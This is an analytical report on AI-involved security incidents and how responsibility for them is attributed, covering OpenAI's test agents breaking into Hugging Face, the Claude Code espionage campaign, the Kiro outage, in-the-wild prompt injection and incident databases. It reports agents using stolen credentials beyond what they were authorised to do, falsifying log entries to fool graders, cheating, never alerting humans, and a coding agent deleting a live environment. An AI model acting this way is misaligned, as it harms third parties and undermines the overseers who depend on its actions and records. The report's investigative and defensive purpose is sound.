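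Wijk and colleagues had classifiers examine 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This awareness rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to join the attack, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did.

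These agents were not simply confused about what they had permission to do, though it is debatable whether an AI can intend something in the way a person can. OpenAI found that training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent was rewarded for copying the answer from a part of the system it was not supposed to reach.

### Agents under somebody else's name

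A log usually records which account was used, but not which person or program was using it. The agents in this attack worked through the accounts of Hugging Face users, an account on another storage service and a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the accounts would have reached several innocent people first.

The same problem arises when an agent sends mail from its owner's account, because only the owner appears in the mail server's log. An investigator also needs a record of what the agent read and which tools it called.

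OpenAI had a similar problem on its own network. Many of its test runs used one shared credential for the internal service, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential alone which run had done something. It removed the shared credential from new runs in early July. Giving each run its own credential makes its activity much easier to trace, as long as agents cannot take each other's credentials.

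The agents also struggled to identify one another, because anyone could post on the message board under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A signature can show that two messages came from the same holder of a key, but not which model wrote them or which company was running that model.

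### Missing and short-lived records

Testing agents on computers that exist for only a few hours is convenient but makes evidence hard to preserve. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its machine had been reset, and an unknown share ended too early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

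To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The board they studied had no earlier messages because OpenAI had replaced the internal service on 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage.

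Other evidence was on websites that neither company controlled. In September, a group of outside researchers found nearly a million links that the agents had created with a link-shortening service and used to store pieces of code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the researchers decoded more than 80,000 programs and other files. Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this set of links. It said their contents duplicated material it already had.

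The links had been public for more than two months, and some contained credentials, which Hugging Face had since cancelled. The researchers found the links while investigating how OpenAI's agents had used a product made by three members of the group. One set of links led to a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network and another mentioned OpenAI's internal service, which suggested a connection with the attack. By then, OpenAI had admitted responsibility. If the links had been found in mid-July, they would have raised the same doubts as the server name in Hugging Face's investigation.

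### Can investigators rely on the agents' own records?

An agent's written reasoning can provide evidence of motive that a victim's log cannot. Here, the agents wrote openly about cheating, and at least one doubted that anyone was recording its thoughts. That makes their reasoning more credible than an explanation an agent gives when questioned later. Written reasoning still does not fully explain why a model acted, as Anthropic found when it examined the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

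Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7% of the transcripts of the agents' actions, the agents had falsified some entries. But OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Neither report explains the difference. They may describe different copies of the records, or OpenAI may count different cases.

The only falsified entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automated grader, and there was little sign that they wanted to mislead human investigators. However, some described harmful changes to Hugging Face's code and files as routine tests. Hugging Face's platform logs provided a separate check on the agents' records, at least for actions that reached its systems.

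The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and say they could not have covered the material in the time available without AI.

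### The limits of the outside inquiry

Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company first offered two days, then invited them back twice when they needed more data. METR and Redwood took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. That period excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it responded, how much damage the intrusion did or how training produced the behaviour. It can therefore help explain what the agents did, but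 it provides little evidence on whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff selected and supplied it. The investigators had no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had shut down, so they could not replay its decisions as Anthropic did in its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes a removal. The details OpenAI withheld included some about how the main model had been trained and used.

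Within these limits, the inquiry was a real check. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand transcripts with the models' reasoning intact, and the investigators tested whether the collection was complete. Their conclusion about the agents' motive differed from OpenAI's first account. They did not verify OpenAI's own technical report, which they had not seen before publication.

Everyone else had to wait for OpenAI to release information. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying that OpenAI was still investigating. The public learned of the May and June warnings from OpenAI's talk in August. OpenAI stresses that the test conditions were unlike those of its products, and it has an interest in saying so. But it also disclosed the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Because that decision reflects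 badly on the company, disclosing it makes the rest of its account more believable.

Other victims may depend on the model's developer even more than Hugging Face did. The two that Anthropic contacted after its own test incidents had not noticed the intrusions, and learned of them only because the company searched its records. An intruder who runs a downloaded model on their own computers may keep no records and has no reason to contact the victim. The victim might still be able to show that an agent attacked it, but would have to identify the intruder from traces such as accounts, payments and rented machines, as in any other break-in.

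## Why do experts disagree about AI's part in a breach?

OpenAI eventually published enough for outsiders to agree on most of what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In other disputed cases, one company holds the records and everyone else has to rely on that company's summary. People may also mean different things when they say AI caused a breach. Some mean that AI carried out most of the breach, others that it made the decisive mistake, and others only that the victim was using an AI product.

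It helps to sort these claims by asking whether the breach would have happened without the AI. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test and use it to identify the causes of an accident. The test gives a clear answer when the AI did nothing that mattered, but it is less useful when AI made an attack faster or larger, or when the harm required both an AI's action and a person's mistake.

### How much did the AI do? The 2025 espionage campaign

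In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a person entered a target into a framework that the hackers had built. The framework divided the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which used ordinary security tools to map the target's systems, look for flaws, try stolen passwords and sort stolen data. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and no task looked harmful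 by itself. At certain points, Claude reported its findings and a person decided whether to continue.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic puts the human contribution at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The estimate rests on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have typed. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.)

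It is unclear what the percentage measures. The full report gives the AI's share as a proportion of "tactical" work but the human share, 10–20%, as a proportion of "total effort". In one of the report's two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, people accounted for only about 3–5% of the time. Either Anthropic measured something other than time or these examples are not typical.

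The pace of the requests is also weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. It shows that people did not write the requests one by one, but the framework was conventional software that kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Claude may therefore have done some of the work by filling in the steps of a plan that people had programmed in advance. Readers cannot tell how many of the decisions were Claude's without seeing the prompts.

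Interviewed for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein, whose team at Anthropic investigated the campaign, was more cautious than the report's headline claims. He says that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. A percentage of tactical work does not include that effort. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but he does not call it fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) is similarly careful, describing the campaign as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous".

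### What the critics wanted to see

Some security researchers doubted that Claude could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asks why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Anthropic's report partly supports him. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

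Others pointed to the small number of successful intrusions. That is a good reason to doubt the method's effectiveness, but it is weak evidence about autonomy, because an agent working without human help can also fail. It is also hard to call the success rate low without knowing how often state hackers break into such targets by other means.

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses and programs the attackers used, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated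 cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that existing defences would probably detect the publicly available tools the hackers used, and that Anthropic did not want anyone to challenge it on this. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

Publishing them would have let outsiders confirm that the campaign took place and perhaps identify who was behind it. It would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, because an attacker's internet address looks the same whether a person or an agent is using it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence more relevant to that question, including the prompts, the failures and how often people had to intervene. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

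The evidence for Chinese involvement is also mostly private. Klein cites similarities with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of roughly nine to six, with no activity at weekends or on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American product, and suggested they wanted people to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good enough to be worth the risk. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

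Any one of the breaches probably could have happened without Claude. The hackers relied mostly on public tools, and a state could presumably have found ten skilled people if it needed them. But without Claude, the group might not have attacked 30 organisations in the same period. Asking whether the breaches would have happened without Claude can therefore give one answer for a single break-in and another for the whole campaign.

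Anthropic now treats AI's part in an attack as a matter of degree. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers the attack's speed, scale and depth. This suits the espionage campaign better than a yes-or-no test, but nobody can observe the same attackers working without AI, so the answer still depends on an investigator's judgement.

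### What the events of 2026 settle

Agents can carry out a long intrusion with little human help, which the strongest sceptics denied in 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them to, and Cathedral's agents found ways into Anthropic's systems, though it is unclear how much Cathedral's staff guided them. These intrusions make Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign more plausible but do not confirm it, because OpenAI's agents mostly used a newer model and ran without the usual safeguards.

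Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the way of working it described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This matches the division of labour in the earlier campaign, but it is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic was again investigating the use of its own models.

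This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups. It also says its evidence on one of them, a Russian espionage operation, is consistent with public reporting about a known group called Midnight Blizzard, and that Microsoft described one of the operation's methods in July. Outsiders can therefore check more of this report than they could in 2025, but they still cannot check how much of the work the AI did.

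The Russian case also weakens one of Beaumont's arguments. He had a good point in 2025, when the attackers were using familiar tools that security products could already detect. In the later operation, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it when they did, so a defender who has blocked one version may soon face another.

None of this shows how often people had to correct Claude in September 2025. Anthropic could answer that from its records, at least for the work done on its service.

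### Who wrote the flaw? Wiz and GitHub

In August 2026, the security company Wiz announced that one AI had written a serious flaw into code belonging to Snowflake, a data-storage company, and that another AI had found it. GitHub, which makes the AI assistant Wiz blamed for the flaw, objected. Wiz and Snowflake largely agree, although some news reports have described the disagreement as one between them.

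The flaw was in an automated process in one of Snowflake's public GitHub projects. When anyone opened an "issue", a public report of a problem, the process inserted the issue's title into a command without making it safe first, so a stranger's text could become part of the command, as in SQL injection. Wiz (2026) says that its Red Agent, an autonomous testing tool, found the flaw on 23 June, five days after it went live. The agent's first attempt to exploit the flaw failed, but it diagnosed and corrected the error and obtained a credential for Snowflake's internal project-tracking system.

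This was a demonstration on a live system, under Snowflake's programme for outsiders to report flaws. Snowflake repaired the process the same day and replaced the credential the next. It says it found no evidence of unauthorised access, and Wiz says the audit logs show that nobody else had used the flaw.

Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for suggesting repairs, wrote a flaw in Snowflake's code lasted about eight hours. According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026), Wiz had relied on a line listing the tool as a co-author. Snowflake had combined several changes into one before adding them to the main code, and the combined entry listed everyone who had contributed to any of them. Swati Khandelwal, a reporter for The Hacker News, read the separate changes and found that Copilot had edited a different file and that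 the unsafe edit, from August 2025, was under a Snowflake engineer's name.

GitHub said after an internal review that a human had written the flawed code and that Copilot Autofix had neither contributed to it nor reviewed it. Wiz then added a correction to its post, which now says it is "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted". The Register, a technology news site, changed its headline from one about an AI breaking the code to one about an AI failing to detect the problem.

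Even the engineer's name does not rule out AI involvement, because the engineer may have accepted an AI's suggestion. GitHub can check whether its own assistant was used, but it might not know if an engineer had pasted in code from another company's model. The engineer could presumably say whether AI was involved, but no published account includes a statement from them.

The companies also disagree about whether an AI had checked the code. Wiz says in its correction that Copilot checked the change and missed the flaw, while GitHub says that Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. The Next Web concludes that both cannot be true. Part of the disagreement may be about names, because elsewhere in its post Wiz attributes the failed check to GitHub Advanced Security, a set of scanning tools. If one of those tools checked the code without Copilot, Wiz would be right that GitHub's automated check missed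 the flaw but wrong to attribute that check to Copilot.

The but-for test has a different result for each part that AI may have played. A person could easily have written the flaw. GitHub warned against this type of mistake in July 2025, a month before the edit, which suggests that programmers were already making it. An attacker also did not need an agent, since any GitHub user could have exploited the flaw, although a person might have taken longer to find it.

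The test does not work for the reviewer. If a check missed the flaw, removing that check changes nothing, because the flaw goes live either way. By that reasoning, no failed safeguard is ever a cause, however badly it performed. It is more useful to ask what a properly working check would have done.

### User error or AI error? Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. No attacker was involved, and no account mentions stolen data. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Its four sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

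Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It told another news outlet that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, according to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*. The company also played down the scale of the outage. Its public statement describes the affected area as one of 39 regions worldwide, while the statement Neowin quotes calls it one of two in mainland China.

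Amazon does not deny in its public statement that Kiro deleted the environment. It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before making such changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. These details help reconcile the accounts, since the Financial Times' sources were describing what carried out the deletion and Amazon was explaining why nothing had prevented it.

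Both the broad permissions and the use of an agent seem to pass the but-for test. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. With the same permissions but no agent, an engineer would probably have tried a less drastic repair, but this is uncertain because nobody has published what the engineer asked Kiro to do. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same change does not establish that a person would have made it. When two causes are both necessary, the test does not show which matters more.

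After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a sensible fix whether the problem was permissions or an agent that might do something drastic, so it does not show which was the cause. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. If so, somebody may have changed that setting, or approved the deletion without understanding it.

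Amazon and several of its employees contradict each other about a second event. The Decoder reports that the employees told the Financial Times about another recent incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, and that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. A disruption to an internal system might fit both statements, but the senior employee spoke of at least two "production" outages, and "production" normally means live services.

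### An AI product in an ordinary theft: Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat program that companies put on their websites to answer questions from potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales-software company, and can connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection depends on an access token, a credential that lets one program use another without asking for a password every time.

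From at least 8 to 18 August 2025, hackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google, which calls the group UNC6395, knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Larsen, one of Google's investigators, writes in the summary *UNC6395* that the hackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services.

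The theft is sometimes described as an attack on an AI agent, as in the headline *Google warns that mass data theft hitting Salesloft AI agent has grown*. The product, Drift, was an AI agent, but the description is misleading about the method. In the published accounts, the hackers used valid tokens to get into Salesforce. They did not trick Drift's model or use it to find data. This was an ordinary break-in, because it would have worked just as well if Drift had been a simple web form with the same connections.

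The Drift breach arose from a risk of connecting services, which companies had before they used AI. One can still reasonably argue that it is an AI risk, because AI products are more useful when they can reach a company's other systems. Their suppliers may therefore come to hold large numbers of tokens, and one theft from a supplier can then expose hundreds of customers. But the right precautions differ from those for attacks on a model. Limiting what each token could reach, or cancelling the tokens sooner, would have helped, whereas training Drift's model to resist prompt injection would not.

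In its first public notice, on 20 August, Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the thefts six days later. Customers who had read only Salesloft's notice might not have known to check for stolen data.

### PromptLock and the 80% claim

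In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program contained prompts for an openly available OpenAI model, which produced the attack code as the program ran. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis.

The program was a research prototype from New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that the doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. They contacted ESET after seeing the announcement.

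Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged the program. iTnews writes that the company took it for working ransomware made by criminals. But Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that ESET's researchers had not seen it in any real attack and thought it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. If so, they correctly judged how developed the program was, and their main mistake was about its likely origin.

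The file contained enough information to answer at most two of the four attribution questions that arose in the Hugging Face case. Its prompts showed that it used AI and which model it called, but not who had written it or why. The but-for test does not apply, because there was no breach. The case is a demonstration that such ransomware is possible.

The second corrected claim, made by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, was that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. The four authors, two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two from the cybersecurity company Safe Security, had examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups they described as using AI.

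That figure equals the total number of attacks by eight named groups, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. Once the authors had classified a group as using AI, they counted all its attacks, whether or not anyone had found AI use in them. If a group had used a chatbot to improve one email, the figure would therefore include every break-in it had carried out with a stolen password. To apply the but-for test, the authors would have needed evidence from each attack, which a list of attackers doesn't provide.

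The paper also uses "AI" loosely. It gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that followed fixed instructions. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT withdrew the paper after security experts ridiculed it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT promised a revised version.

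The withdrawal does not show that criminals rarely use AI in ransomware attacks. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* notes that criminals already use AI for extortion, as in the campaign against 17 organisations that Anthropic reported in August 2025. But estimating the percentage of ransomware attacks that involve AI would require examining a representative sample.

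### Who gains from blaming or clearing AI?

Some of the disputed claims came from companies that sell security. Safe Security's employees helped write the ransomware paper, and Wiz's announcement advertised an AI agent that could find flaws quickly. Wiz also belongs to Google, while GitHub and Copilot belong to Microsoft, so each side had a reason to make a competitor look bad. These interests don't show that anyone was dishonest, but they may help explain why Wiz published its claim about Copilot before checking the separate changes, which were public.

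The espionage report made Claude look capable but its safeguards look weak, so Anthropic had the same mixed incentives as when it reported the extortion campaign. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* argues that AI companies may promote their products by describing the harm those products can do. In October 2025, before the espionage report was published, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it.

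Amazon had a clearer reason to play down AI's part, since it sells Kiro to other companies. Blaming a wrongly configured role puts the fault on an employee rather than the product. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had motives, since some were unhappy that the company was pushing them to use AI tools. Because they are anonymous, readers cannot judge how close they were to the outage.

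A company that has lost data may also prefer to blame AI, because an attack by AI sounds harder to prevent than one that exploited a basic security lapse. Critics can have interests too. Murray, for example, discloses past funding from Google and Facebook, whose models compete with Anthropic's.

Some admissions in these cases are more credible because they went against the company's interest, as OpenAI's did about its June alert. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Claude invented results, and Wiz had nothing to gain by withdrawing the most newsworthy part of its story. Amazon's statement contains no comparable admission about Kiro, so although it may still be true, readers have less reason to rely on it.

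### Who may be legally responsible?

A victim can't sue a model, so they have to sue a person or company behind it. The intruder is the obvious choice but may be unknown or out of reach. In negligence cases, American and English courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. They then ask further questions, such as whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm. These further questions let a court assign responsibility when the harm had several necessary causes, as in the Kiro outage.

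The table gives examples of who might have to answer for a breach. The examples illustrate the different roles and do not imply that any of these companies broke the law.

| Party | Example | Why it might be responsible | What would complicate a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Anthropic, in the espionage campaign | It ran the service that the hackers misused | The hackers deceived its safeguards, and the victims may not have been its customers |
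| Deployer, which puts the agent to work | A company whose sales agent emails out private data | It chose the agent's tools and permissions | The flaw may be in a product it bought |
| Tester | OpenAI, in the Hugging Face intrusion | It ran the agents and had seen warning signs | Laws against hacking usually depend on what somebody intended |
| Supplier | Salesloft, in the Drift thefts | It provided the connection that the thieves used | Its contracts may limit what it owes, and customers chose which services to connect |

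One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and tester in the Hugging Face case. After the incidents in Anthropic's tests, Anthropic and its supplier, Irregular, might disagree about who should have checked the internet connection. Their contract could settle how they share the cost, but it would not bind the three organisations that Claude broke into.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares the summer's test incidents and considers several grounds for legal liability. Breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate, and GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agents run by the UK AI Security Institute had violated its terms. Laws against unauthorised access may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The institute's agents also invented identities, which raises the question of misrepresentation. The firm stresses that all three incidents happened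 in tests with reduced safeguards, so they are an imperfect guide to liability for ordinary products.

What the agent understood may matter less in court than it does to AI researchers. Lowenstein Sandler thinks that evidence about whether an agent knew its target was real could affect how investigators judge the agent's supervision and whether the harm was foreseeable. But it does not establish what any person knew or intended. A company could therefore be negligent even if its agent believed everything was a simulation.

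Stolen AI accounts can lead investigators to the wrong party. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. In another case, criminals stole a company's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider's records would at first have linked those attacks to the key's owner, who would then need its own records to show that someone else had used the key.

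Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies prepare for such disputes by choosing one important task an agent performs and trying to reconstruct it from records alone. They should be able to find out what instructions the agent received, which model and credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. They should also check who could have edited the records and whether the records would still exist after 90 days. Amazon's internal review of the Kiro outage may answer many of these questions, but Amazon has published only the review's conclusion.

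## How often does this happen outside research?

Nobody knows how often AI agents leak data or cause damage in ordinary use. The published figures count different things, such as hostile web pages, reports of damage and news stories, so they can't be meaningfully added together. None of the collections records how much people used agents, so they can't be used to calculate a rate either. A hundred incidents among a thousand agents would be far more worrying than a hundred among a hundred million.

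### Hostile text on public web pages

To find out whether attackers really use indirect prompt injection, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2–3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers picked out pages containing known injection phrases. Most were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote such phrases to explain them. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and check whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

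Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, or came from site owners who wanted AI summaries to add context or recommend their business. Other site owners tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and thought most of the authors were individuals running experiments or pranks. It found few advanced attacks, although researchers had published data-theft methods in 2025.

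The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published that percentage without the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also measures attempts, which may fail because an agent never visits the hostile page or reads it and ignores the instruction.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login. It also doesn't include attacks sent by email, the route that EchoLeak used. The search method is a bigger problem for judging attackers' skill, because a scan that starts from known phrases tends to find overt commands and miss reframed requests like those Rahman and Kim tested. The scan may therefore make attackers look less skilled than they are. Google acknowledges that it might have missed uncommon wording.

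The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Google also found a promotional injection that an automated marketing program had apparently written.

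### Damage with no attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, searched for agent faults in 7,246 public records dating from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, the security press, online forums and other sources. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records and select relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 "verified" cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm with no outside attacker.

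It is not clear exactly what the 188 cases have in common. Elsewhere in the study, Halamish and Tokarev use the same number for cases that involved companies' live systems, which is a different criterion. They also sort their cases by type, but the counts add up to 218, not 188 or 344, and they do not explain the difference.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
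| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

The evidence for individual cases varies. The nine-second deletion of a production database happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder described the loss publicly, and recovery took more than two days. Other cases each rest on a single complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page, such as a user's report that the agent deleted much of a Windows drive while running unsupervised for 40 minutes.

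Some cases do not involve an AI agent in the usual sense. The study counts robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a Sears chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database. The Sears leak seems to have come from a badly configured database, not from anything the chatbot did. Some cases may also be duplicates. Three each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from agents stuck in a loop. These could be separate accidents, but the identical sums suggest that people may have retold one story with different details.

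Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, since wider use would cause more accidents even if each agent became safer. But wider use also means more people can post about accidents, and journalists may have become more interested after the first well-known cases. The increase is probably real, but the study doesn't measure its size reliably.

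Cyera also has a commercial interest in the result. Its post *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, a product meant to address this kind of problem.

### Agents that knowingly overstepped

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A case can qualify without causing any damage, but a mistake does not count, even if it destroys a database. METR's list and Cyera's therefore cover different problems, although both concern incidents without an attacker.

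Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, so they did not happen outside research. METR chose them as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

The list doesn't show which company's agents behave worst, because a company that published nothing would contribute no public cases. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about a single model, Mythos Preview, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have had more incidents, or it may have described them in more detail.

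In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any of the cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on such a list. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

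METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents "routinely" deceived users or overstepped their limits when tasks were hard. This conclusion is based partly on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

### How the OECD's monitor counts news

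The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the database that presented several researchers' demonstrations as actual thefts. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor works:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those related to AI.
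2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused actual harm, as hazards, which could plausibly cause it, or as unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If they disagree with the event's label, the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles.

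The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Under its definitions, a flaw that researchers found and a company fixed should count as a hazard at most, but two entries show that such a flaw can get the same label as a real breach.

| Subject of the entry | What happened | Label | Type of harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce | Capsule demonstrated flaws, with no known victims | Incident | Economic or property |
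| Hugging Face | Agents broke into live systems and gained access to internal data and credentials | Incident | Economic or property, and reputational |

In the first entry, the OECD records that data leaked "despite patches and safety mechanisms". This might be a garbled version of Capsule's claim that data could still leave Copilot Studio after Microsoft's fix. Anyone using the monitor to tally breaches would count the demonstration the same as the intrusion.

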